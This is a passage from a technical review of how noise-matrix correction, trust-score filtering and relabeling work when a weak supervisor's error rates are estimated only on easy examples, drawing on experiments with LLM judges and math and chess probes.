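The marks alone don't reveal the mistake, because the supervisor would also mark 15% of the hard solutions as flawed if the easy rates held and 11% were flawed. A confidence interval doesn't reveal it either. The standard formula, which Lee and colleagues use, accounts for the limited number of gold labels and pool examples but not for a difference between the gold and pool examples. With 600 sound and 400 flawed gold solutions, and 50,000 hard solutions in the pool, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 13%.

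Fiedler derives the error that results from using another group's rates. In the notation used here, it is

error in the estimated share = [(share sound) × (rise in a) − (share flawed) × (rise in b)] / (1 − a − b),

where a and b are the gold set's rates and the rises are measured from there. In the example, only b rises, by 0.65, so the error is −0.40 × 0.65 / 0.90, or −29 percentage points. Extra false alarms push the estimate up and extra misses push it down, so the two can cancel. The table shows what the easy matrix, with a = b = 5%, does under four patterns of error on hard solutions. The middle columns show the corrected probability that a solution is flawed.

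| Errors on hard solutions | Flawed solution | Sound solution | Estimated share flawed (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on easy ones | 1.00 | 0.00 | 40% |
| Both rates 35% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Misses 70%, false alarms 5% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Misses 5%, false alarms 49% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 69% |

A rise in both rates distorts the estimated share much less than a rise in one, even though the supervisor in the second row mislabels more solutions (35%) than the one in the third (31%). The overall noise rate therefore poorly predicts how badly a correction will fail.

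### Judges calibrated on one group of answers and used on another

Research on language models that judge other models' answers gives direct evidence of what happens when a judge's error rates differ from those on the gold examples, which this literature calls the calibration set.

Fiedler used answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A judge model received each answer's reasoning, without the chosen letter, and labeled whether it led to the correct answer. The exam's answer key provided the gold labels. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and used them to correct both models' scores on the rest, as a developer might to reduce labeling.

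Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's rates failed badly in biology with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The judge's raw score for Gemma was 69.9%, and the correction lowered it to 24.4%. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected scores put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With the measured rates, Fiedler's formula predicts a corrected score of about 31% for Gemma, so the mismatch in rates accounts for most of the error.

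The size of the error also depends on the denominator, 1 − a − b, known as *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On Qwen's biology answers J was 0.38, so the correction multiplied every mismatch by 2.6. For the supervisor in the worked example, J is 0.90 on the easy gold set, so the multiplier is only 1.1, and almost all of the 29-point error came from the mismatch itself. Easy gold examples typically give a high J, which limits the amplification but does not reduce the mismatch.

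In biology, the estimator still failed when the noise rates were measured on Gemma's own answers. J was only 0.09, and the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0 to 100%. A different estimator came closer, at 81%. It starts from Gemma's accuracy on a calibration set of its own answers and uses the judge's marks only to refine that figure. Applying it to hard solutions would require gold labels for some of them, which the developer in this case lacks.

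Fiedler suggests comparing J between the two groups before sharing rates, and treating a clear difference as a strong warning. The check worked in biology, where the difference was far from zero. In mathematics, with the same judge, the interval for the difference included zero, so the check gave no clear warning, but the shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when the two were practically level. Fiedler also warns that the proposed checks would miss a mismatch between the calibration answers and the answers the judge scores later, which is the kind of mismatch an easy gold set causes.

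These failures came from a change of model rather than a change in difficulty, since Gemma and Qwen answered the same questions with similar accuracy. The biology result therefore shows how large the damage can be, but not how often easy calibration sets cause it.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Lee and colleagues, who simulated a judge with fixed error rates and a test set in which half of the answers were correct. They varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased at every share. Three alternatives that also use calibration data became biased whenever the calibration share differed from the test share. One of these was the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, which adds the judge's average error on the calibration set to its raw score.

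Lee and colleagues also tested their method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' responses. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. But they split the votes at random into calibration and test sets, so the judge's error rates matched across the two sets by design. They acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could make the rates differ between datasets.

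### A correct average can be wrong at every difficulty

If the developer could draw gold examples at random from the whole pool, the noise matrix would be the correct average. This repairs the total but not the corrections to individual labels. Take a pool that is half easy and half hard, with 40% of each half flawed and the error rates of the worked example. The average miss rate is 37.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The supervisor marks 41% of the easy half and 15% of the hard half as flawed, or 28% overall, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the pool is

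(0.28 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.375) = 40%,

as it should be. Applied to each half separately, though, the same matrix gives 63% for the easy solutions and 17% for the hard ones.

The pool's matrix also gives a hard solution that is certainly flawed a 43% probability (0.25 / 0.575) of being flawed. This is better than the 28% from the easy matrix, but the classifier still calls the solution sound. So even a perfectly estimated matrix for the pool fails on the solutions that most need correcting.

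*Noisy Ostracods* (2024) found something similar on real data. The dataset contains images of ostracods, which are tiny crustaceans, with labeling mistakes that arose naturally. Its creators checked the labels by hand, computed the true noise matrix for the whole dataset and used it to train a classifier. The classifier still did poorly, and they suggest that errors in this dataset depend on more than the true class.

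Noise correction may also fail for reasons other than inaccurate noise rates. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the exact noise matrix and trained them for a long time. Test accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training, then fell back to the same level.

The two-class case shows how this happens. Suppose that the supervisor has marked a hard solution as sound. Even with the true hard rates, the classifier's predicted probability for that mark is

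0.95(1 − s) + 0.70s,

which is highest at s = 0. The best fit to a single mark is therefore to copy it. The correction works only while the classifier has to treat many similar solutions alike. If 30% of a group of similar solutions have a "flawed" mark, the best common value is s = 1. A large network that trains long enough can memorise each mark separately, and the advantage disappears. Poor results with a true matrix, as in *Noisy Ostracods*, could come from memorisation, from noise that varies within classes, or from both.

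A single matrix has worked well in some experiments even when the noise wasn't class-conditional. In *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021), Kye, Choi and colleagues re-estimated one class-level matrix from a few clean examples at every training step. They achieved the best accuracy known at the time on Clothing1M, a million shop photographs whose label errors vary with the image. But *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods which estimate a matrix did substantially worse when the noise depended on the image than when errors were spread evenly over the classes. An average matrix seems to help when much of the noise consists of regular confusions between classes, such as one type of garment for another. The clean images in Clothing1M come from the same collection as the noisy ones, so Kye and colleagues'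 result doesn't show that a matrix estimated from easy images would have worked as well.

### Methods that pick their own easy examples

Many developers have no gold labels and estimate the matrix from the weak labels. The usual approach relies on *anchor points*. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) defines these as examples that almost surely belong to a particular class. If a solution is certainly flawed, the chance that the supervisor marks it "sound" is the miss rate. Under class-conditional noise, this rate is the same for every flawed solution, so the method can estimate it from the most obviously flawed ones.

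De Juan and colleagues refine this idea by training a selector for each class to accept at least a set share of the examples, with as few as possible that have other weak labels. The frequencies of the weak labels among the accepted examples then fill that class's part of the matrix. They prove that with two classes and 1,000 accepted examples, the estimate is within 9 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability, if all accepted examples truly belong to the class and the selector is the best possible.

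The guarantee holds only for class-conditional noise. In the half-easy, half-hard pool, the solutions most likely to be marked "flawed" are the easy flawed ones, 95% of which have that mark. The selector would choose these, so the method would estimate a miss rate of 5% and arrive at the easy matrix even though it had access to the whole pool. The average miss rate of 37.5% and the hard miss rate of 70% would both fall outside the 9-point margin.

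CANOLA, the system in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also selects examples but uses them differently. It trains one network on all weak labels and selects the examples whose labels match its predictions. A second, "reliable" network learns from this presumably clean subset. In later rounds, an example's label must match both networks' predictions for the example to join the subset. The reliable network then estimates the true class of every example in the dataset. CANOLA compares these estimates with the weak labels to fill a single noise matrix, continues training the reliable network through this matrix, and blends the network's predictions into the labels. It repeats this cycle several times.

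Nguyen and colleagues tested CANOLA on labels from realistic sources. On RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, CANOLA reduced the share of wrong labels from 35.9% to 21.2%. On news articles labeled by automatically written rules, the share fell from 44.1% to 16.4%. Much of the improvement came from the matrix. When they relabeled the photographs with the reliable network alone, without the stage that trains through the matrix, 32.6% of the labels were still wrong. On news articles labeled by a language model, the reliable network alone made the labels slightly worse, while the full system improved them.

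CANOLA fills its matrix from the whole dataset, but hard examples affect it only through the reliable network's predictions of their true classes. In the half-easy, half-hard pool, a network that detected every flaw would give the correct average miss rate of 37.5%. If the network instead classified all the hard flawed solutions as sound, the matrix would show a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, because the hard flaws that the supervisor missed would count as correct marks and the few it caught would count as false alarms.

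Nguyen and colleagues don't break their results down by difficulty, so it is unclear how often this happens. In one of their examples, the vision-language model had labeled a photograph of a railway station a stadium. The picture has few features specific to railways, and neither CANOLA nor any competing method corrected the label. Reducing the share of wrong labels didn't always produce a better classifier. On one set of medical scans, CANOLA lowered that share from 17.9% to 14.8%, but the score of a classifier trained on the labels fell from 86.8 to 82.7 out of 100. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it matters which labels a method corrects, as well as how many.

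### When easy rates are good enough

How closely the error rates on hard solutions must match those on easy ones depends on what the developer wants from the correction. To get correct probabilities for individual solutions, the developer needs both a and b to be the same on easy and hard solutions. The share of flawed solutions can differ, as it does in Lee and colleagues' simulation.

Correct verdicts require less. A certainly flawed hard solution has q = 1 − b, with b the hard miss rate, and a certainly sound one has q equal to the hard false-alarm rate. The classifier gets both right if these values fall on the correct sides of the threshold from the easy matrix:

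hard miss rate < (1 − a + b) / 2, and hard false-alarm rate < (1 + a − b) / 2,

where a and b are now the easy rates. With a = b = 0.05, both hard rates only have to stay below 50%. The easy rates can then be wrong by a factor of nine without changing a verdict on a clear case. With the verifier's easy rates of 0.6% and 40%, the limits are 70% for misses and 30% for false alarms, which is why a false-alarm rate of 49% led to wrong verdicts. For solutions whose true label is itself uncertain given the classifier's inputs, the margins are narrower.

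These limits apply to a classifier that estimates q accurately. They also show that the matrix adds little in the symmetric case, since an uncorrected classifier would give the same verdicts. The correction can improve verdicts only when the easy rates are unequal, and on hard solutions only if the hard rates are also unequal in the same direction.

An estimated total can still be right when both error rates change on hard solutions, as long as the effects of the changes cancel. If half of the solutions in a group are flawed, an equal rise in the false-alarm and miss rates leaves the Rogan–Gladen estimate exactly right. But a developer can't count on this without knowing the hard rates, and a stable overall noise rate is not enough. Suppose a supervisor errs on 19% of easy solutions and 19% of hard ones. Its false-alarm and miss rates are both 19% on the easy solutions, but 5% and 40% on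 the hard ones. If 40% of the hard solutions are flawed, the supervisor marks 27% of all hard solutions as flawed, and correcting that figure with the easy rates gives an estimate of 13%.

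## Trust scores and example weights learned on easy examples

A noise matrix assigns the same error rates to every flawed solution, easy or hard. A trust score is estimated separately for each weak label, so it can be lower for a label on a ten-page argument than for one on a short calculation. But the model that predicts these scores is trained on the gold set, which here contains only easy examples.

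### Fitting and using the scores

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes the main kinds of predictor. The simplest uses the weak model's stated confidence. Others are *probes*, which are small classifiers that take the weak model's internal activations as input. A third kind is a language model fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is correct. The small network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues train is a probe that takes the weak model's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer.

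A filter can keep either the labels with scores above a cut-off or the n labels with the highest scores. Weighting multiplies each label's contribution to the training loss by its score, so a label with a score of 0.3 counts a third as much as one with a score of 0.9.

### Ranking and calibration

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It tends to rise with the size of the gold set. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' probe reached an AUC of 0.76 with 100 gold labels, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

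Scores are calibrated when their values match the share of labels that are correct. For example, 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. An error of 0.10 means that confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average.

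By the same Bayes' rule argument as in the first section, scores are too high on hard examples if fewer labels are correct there, even when the evidence for each label is as good as before. Suppose that 90% of the weak labels on the easy gold examples are correct, and that the predictor gives one label a score of 0.95. The odds that a label is correct start at 9 to 1, and a score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The features of this label have therefore multiplied the odds by 19/9, or 2.1, which is their *likelihood ratio*. If only 40% of the weak labels on hard examples are correct, the same features give odds of

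(0.4 / 0.6) × 2.1 = 1.4,

which is a probability of 0.58. The predictor still outputs 0.95, because its starting odds come from the easy examples. For a hard label to be correct with probability 0.95, its score would have to be 0.996.

The scores still rank hard examples correctly against each other, because they are all too high but keep the same order. The ranking fails when a pool mixes easy and hard examples. An easy label with a score of 0.90 is correct 90% of the time, but it ranks below a hard label with a score of 0.95 that is correct 58% of the time.

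The purity of the kept labels also depends on the share of labels that were correct before filtering, even when the filter separates correct from wrong labels equally well. If a filter keeps half of the correct labels and 5% of the wrong ones, its purity is 99% when 90% of the original labels are correct, 87% when 40% are, and 64% when 15% are.

### From MATH to Omni-MATH

Uzunoğlu and colleagues come closest to testing scores learned on an easy gold set. They fitted probes on MATH and applied them to the answers that three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) gave to olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 and the purity was 68% to 73%. In chess, where the gold examples and the pool came from the same collection of puzzles, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.93 and the purity was 93% to 95%.

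Omni-MATH problems have difficulty ratings, and purity varied greatly between them. These are the results for the smallest model, counting an answer as correct if either a parsing program or the dataset's own judge model accepted it:

| Difficulty | Problems in the pool | Labels kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
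| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

The two hardest levels make up two thirds of the pool but only an eighth of the labels kept. The filter discarded nearly all the hard labels, and most of the few it kept were wrong. All the kept labels passed the same cut-off, yet four in five were correct on the easiest problems and only about one in five on the hardest. We would expect this pattern from the odds example, although some of the hard labels may have passed narrowly. With the 8-billion-parameter model as weak supervisor, the filter kept 53 labels at the hardest level, of which 45% were correct.

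The strong models still learned well from the filtered labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the kept labels, and tested them on AIME. Training on filtered labels produced 89% to 92% of the improvement over the untrained model that training on true labels did. For instance, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 10.9% to 22.0% with the smallest model's filtered labels and to 22.9% with true labels.

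However, the filter accounts for only a small part of that gain. Unfiltered weak labels recovered 73% to 85%, so filtering added 0.6 to 2.4 points of accuracy. Even for the "unfiltered" set, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the weak model's true accuracy at each difficulty level to set the mix of difficulties, so it was not a plain random sample.

True labels also determined how many examples each method kept. For Omni-MATH, the number was the count of problems that the weak model had answered correctly, multiplied by the filter's purity on its training data. For multiple-choice questions it was the count of correct weak labels, up to 2,000. Only in chess was it a fixed 50,000. Uzunoğlu and colleagues never used true labels to choose individual examples, and every method had the same budget, so the comparison between methods is fair. But a developer with gold labels only for easy problems doesn't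 know how many hard labels are correct. A filter that keeps twice as many labels as there are correct ones can't exceed 50% purity, however good its ranking. (A small labeled sample of the target problems could set the cut-off instead.)

The models that set the ceiling were trained on an equal number of true labels, a few hundred from a pool of 2,749 problems. A recovery of 90% therefore means that filtered weak labels were nearly as good as the same number of true ones. Someone who could obtain true labels for the whole pool, including the 1,847 hardest problems, might do considerably better.

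### Grade-school problems to competition problems

Qwen models sometimes improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are meaningless. To rule this out as an explanation for their results, Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran one experiment with Gemma 3 1B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model. Training on unfiltered labels lowered the Llama model's MATH-500 score from 45.8% to 43.0%. Training on filtered labels instead raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true labels. By the paper's formula this is a recovery of 89%, although the paper reports 92%.

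The paper is inconsistent about which datasets this experiment used. The table in the main text lists the Gemma filter under MATH, but the full table in the appendix lists it as trained on MATH and tested on Omni-MATH. According to another appendix, the gold set was GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the pool was the MATH training set. This last version is the most plausible, because the filter's purity was 95%, while the larger Qwen models reached only 68% to 73% on Omni-MATH.

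If so, this is a second easy-to-hard test, with a much better outcome at nearly the same AUC (0.84). The outcome was probably better because the filter was more selective. It kept 500 of about 7,500 labels. Gemma answered 44% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, so the pool may have contained more than 3,000 correct labels, and the filter needed to find only a small fraction of them. On Omni-MATH, the budget was instead tied to the total number of correct labels.

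Uzunoğlu and colleagues also moved probes from MMLU to five other sets of multiple-choice questions, where students recovered 93% to 114% of the gain from true labels. These sets are not harder than MMLU, so the result is little evidence about hard examples. The AUC was almost perfect on ARC and OpenBookQA but only 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. A likely reason is that the large training split distributed with MMLU takes some of its questions from ARC and OpenBookQA.

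### Easy puzzles in chess

The chess puzzles have ratings as well, and with Qwen3-0.6B as the weak supervisor the filter clearly favored easy ones. Easy puzzles might help a student by themselves, whatever the quality of their labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this with a control group of unfiltered weak labels that had the same mix of ratings as the filtered ones. They also trained students on the filtered puzzles with true labels in place of the weak ones. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that students of four sizes solved:

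| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered, same difficulty as the filtered set | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| True labels, ordinary puzzles | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| True labels, filtered puzzles | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

The easier mix accounted for most of the filter's benefit in the smallest student and about a third in the next smallest. It slightly lowered accuracy in the two largest, so their gains most likely came from the cleaner labels.

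Replacing the filtered labels with true ones made every student slightly worse. The dataset accepts only one move per puzzle, and the filtered labels differed from that move in 4.7% of cases. According to the chess engine Stockfish, many of the differing moves were as strong as the official solution or stronger. Filtering can also work when repeated. When each student became the weak supervisor of the next larger one, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2%.

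Results were worse in another family of models. With OLMo2-1B as the weak supervisor, 93% of the filtered labels were correct, but the 7-billion-parameter student solved 41.2% of the puzzles, compared with 52.9% after training on true labels. For the 13-billion-parameter student, the gap was 13 points. The 7% of labels that were wrong seem too few to explain these gaps. The choice of puzzles may explain them, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not run the difficulty control for this family.

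All these scores are averages over the test puzzles, so they could hide a loss on the hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, the models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Calibration as problems get harder

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of calibration. Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before settling on a final one. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on MATH to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct, then tested them on AIME. On MATH itself, the probes for five models had calibration errors between 0.03 and 0.07.

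| Model | Correct answers, MATH | Correct answers, AIME | AUC on AIME | Calibration error on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77% | 35% | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 26% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80% | 43% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 83% | 51% | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84% | 55% | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The ranking held up reasonably well in every case. Calibration got worse, and tended to worsen more when the share of correct answers fell further, as the odds example would suggest. But the AIME test had only about 30 problems, and the shares of correct answers come from the training problems, so this pattern is only suggestive. Transfer also doesn't explain all of the error, since probes trained on AIME had errors of 0.09 to 0.14. For a sixth model, QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH had an error of 0.07 on AIME, about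 the same as a probe trained on AIME.

Other kinds of shift have similar effects. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes predictors of whether a guardrail (a program that screens language models' inputs or outputs for security risks) made the right decision. On 13 datasets not used to train them, every predictor kept a high AUC, but even the best-calibrated predictor had an average calibration error of 0.206.

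Adjusting confidence scores on one dataset doesn't necessarily improve them on another. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a calibration method that worked well on familiar data did worse than the model's raw token probabilities when transferred from one mathematical dataset to another. A second version, which learned more of its procedure from data, remained the best calibrated of the methods that need only one answer per question.

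A language model's stated confidence can be used in place of a learned score and requires no gold labels, but it can be too high on hard tasks. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from life tables. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the true probability was 10%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but not enough. The effect was much weaker in the five models that their developers market as reasoning models, so newer supervisors may be less prone to it.

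When the type of task changes, trust scores can lose nearly all their ability to rank correct labels above incorrect ones. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC's science questions, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on ARC. Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied a probe trained on chess to multiple-choice questions and obtained an AUC of 0.56, although its calibration error was only 0.03. A predictor that gives every label roughly the average chance of being correct is well calibrated but useless for filtering, so a low calibration error alone is no reason to trust the scores.

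### Spotting hard problems or wrong labels

A probe can get a high AUC just by recognising problems on which the weak supervisor tends to fail. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, separated this ability from the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones on the same problem. They had two open models write programs and judge whether each program was correct, and trained predictors of whether the verdict was right. The verdicts correspond to weak labels and the predictions to trust scores.

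They then trained the predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another. For the model Qwen3-Coder, the AUC was 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the predictor. When they compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, every predictor had an AUC of 0.62. The better predictors had scored higher because they recognised problems on which the judge was unreliable. This doesn't hold for every supervisor, since with the other model, gpt-oss-20b, an ordinary probe did almost as well within problems (0.65) as across them (0.67).

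Changing the benchmark hurt probe performance more than changing the language did. When Campos and colleagues moved Qwen3-Coder's probe from LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) to BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries), its AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.48, slightly below chance. The model's own confidence in its verdicts, which needs no training labels, had an AUC of 0.55 on BigCodeBench.

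An experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggests that chess probes partly detect hard puzzles too. A probe using activations from the end of the question, before the model had produced its move, still had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.96 at the end of the answer. Some of the signal probably comes from the puzzle itself, although the activations may already encode the model's move.

Filtering with a trust score that mainly reflects problem difficulty still increases the share of correct labels in the remaining data, because labels on hard problems are more often wrong. But it does so by removing hard problems, including those with correct labels.

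### What filtering throws away

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this loss as they made a filter stricter. They sampled ten answers per question from the weak model and kept a question if enough of the answers agreed, rather than learning trust scores from gold labels. Stricter thresholds left cleaner labels but easier questions. On MATH's scale from 1 to 5, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66. Some topics also became rarer, with counting and probability falling from 10.8% of the questions to 4.3%.

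Accuracy on 500 MATH test questions first rose with the threshold and then fell:

| Agreement required | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek 67B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 22.6% | not reported |
| True labels | 33.2% | 19.6% |

When full agreement was required, the Llama model scored below its weak supervisor's 23.8%. The best threshold was 70% for one pair of models and 30% for the other, so a developer couldn't have reused one pair's threshold for the other. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of difficult and varied questions. However, a stricter threshold also leaves fewer questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a smaller training set from that of an easier one. Having the trained strong model re-answer the discarded questions recovered some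 of them and raised Llama's best score to 35.2%, a gain of four test questions.

Burns and colleagues had already tried discarding labels in which the weak model was not confident. This helped only when the weak labels were very poor, with about 60% accuracy. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) reports a case in which no threshold was strict enough. A model trained on 14,472 original human preference labels had an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of 59.5. Adding 130,248 weak labels lowered it to 52.1, and adding only the 956 most confident ones still lowered it, to 57.7. By contrast, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports that students did better when trained without the questions on which the weak supervisor's answers varied between repeated queries.

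A developer arguably needs the scores only to rank examples. The strong model may already have most of the relevant ability, so that a clean set of easy examples is enough to bring it out. Miscalibrated scores would then do little harm, because the developer keeps only the highest-ranked examples, and losing the hard examples would matter little. The AIME results support this argument, since students came close to the ceiling even though 83% of the labels kept from the smallest weak model were on the two easiest levels of Omni-MATH.

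But that ceiling came from an equally small set of true labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the discarded problems would have helped. Burns and colleagues have some evidence that such problems do help. On a range of language tasks, they trained models on equal numbers of correctly labeled examples and varied only how hard the examples could be. Allowing harder ones generally improved accuracy, except for small models that could not fit them. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well. Filtering therefore seems a good way to raise average accuracy when many weak labels are wrong. But it mostly removes hard examples rather than correcting their labels, so the strong model's performance on them depends on easy-to-hard generalization.

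### Weights instead of a cut-off

Weighting keeps the hard examples in the training set, but it relies on the values of the scores. If a group of hard labels all have a score of 0.95 but only 58% are correct, they count almost as much as easy labels that are 95% reliable, and 42% of their total weight goes to errors. Recalibrating the weight to 0.58 would reduce the group's influence, but the same share of its weight would still go to errors. With two possible labels, the developer can do better by training towards a probability, for example 58% "sound" and 42% "flawed", but this works only if the 58% is accurate. Uzunoğlu and colleagues mention weighting as a possible use of trust scores but test only filtering.

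*Meta-learned weights* need no estimate of whether a label is correct. The developer takes a trial training step on a batch of pool examples, measures the strong model's loss on the gold set, and raises the weights of those examples that helped to lower it. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on pool example i, wᵢ its weight, G the gradient of the average loss on the gold set, and η the size of the step. For a small step,

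change in gold loss ≈ −η × Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ · G).

An example gains weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to G, meaning that learning from it also improves the model on the gold examples. In ordinary use this lowers the weight of mislabeled examples, because learning from them usually makes the model worse on correctly labeled examples of the same kind.

With an all-easy gold set, G reflects only what the model still gets wrong on easy examples. If a correctly labeled hard proof would teach the model a technique that no easy solution uses, its gradient has little in common with G, so its weight stays near zero. A mislabeled hard proof can receive a large weight if fitting its label happens to help on easy solutions, perhaps by making the model more likely to accept short arguments. Later in training, once a strong model confidently gets all the easy gold examples right, G is close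 to zero and the remaining small differences between weights are mostly noise.

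## Relabeling hard examples with models trained on easy answers

Relabeling could keep the hard examples that filtering discards and correct their wrong labels, but only if a model trained on easy examples labels hard ones correctly.

### Learning the task and learning the supervisor's errors

The gold set can teach a relabeling model how to do the task, which here means telling sound solutions from flawed ones. It can also teach the model how the weak supervisor errs. Bayes' rule separates the two kinds of knowledge:

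p(y | x, ỹ) ∝ p(y | x) · p(ỹ | y, x).

The factor p(y | x) is the model's own judgment of the solution, before it takes the weak label into account. The factor p(ỹ | y, x) is the chance that the supervisor gives this solution this weak label if the true label is y. (The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.)

Knowledge of the task may carry over to hard examples. A large language model was already trained on plenty of hard mathematics during pretraining, and easy gold labels may only need to show it how to apply that knowledge. But pretraining doesn't teach the model which errors a particular supervisor makes. The model can learn those only from examples where the weak label differs from the gold label, and an easy gold set has few of them. If 2% of the weak labels on 1,000 easy solutions are wrong, the model has 20 errors to learn from. All 20 could be misjudged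 calculations, with no case in which the supervisor missed a gap in a ten-page argument.

A model that is good at the task can therefore still relabel badly. Suppose it gives a hard solution an 80% chance of being flawed, or odds of 4 to 1, and the supervisor has marked the solution as sound. On easy solutions the supervisor misses 5% of flaws and accepts 95% of sound solutions. With these rates, the odds of a flaw become

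4 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.21,

which is a probability of 17%, so the model keeps the "sound" mark. If the supervisor misses 70% of flaws on hard solutions, as in the earlier worked example, the correct odds are 4 × 0.70 / 0.95 = 2.9, or a probability of 75%, and the model should have changed the label.

The developer can avoid this mistake by hiding the weak labels from the relabeling model, which then answers from p(y | x) alone. The model loses any information the weak labels contain about hard examples, but only its knowledge of the task has to generalize from easy examples to hard ones. Most of the experiments below test this generalization, since they train models on correct easy answers and involve no weak supervisor.

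### School questions and college questions

The most optimistic results come from Hase and colleagues (2024), who used four datasets: ARC, GSM8K, the high-school and college science questions in MMLU, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. They measured hardness in seven ways, though no dataset had all seven measures. Six reflected what makes a question hard for people: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly models with about 7 billion parameters predicted the answer.

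They gave open models of up to about 70 billion parameters either eight to ten solved examples in the prompt or, in most of the training runs, 160 examples to train on. The examples were all easy or all hard, and the test questions were all hard. The ceiling for recovery here is the score with hard examples. For Llama 2 70B with examples in the prompt, the results were:

| Questions | Hardness measure | Recovery | 95% margin of error |
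|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 points |
| ARC | Type of thinking | 100% | ±20 points |
| MMLU science | High school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |

Easy examples thus recovered 70% to 100% of the gain from hard ones. Only the ARC results by grade and type of thinking are precise, though. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the recovery was not quite significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

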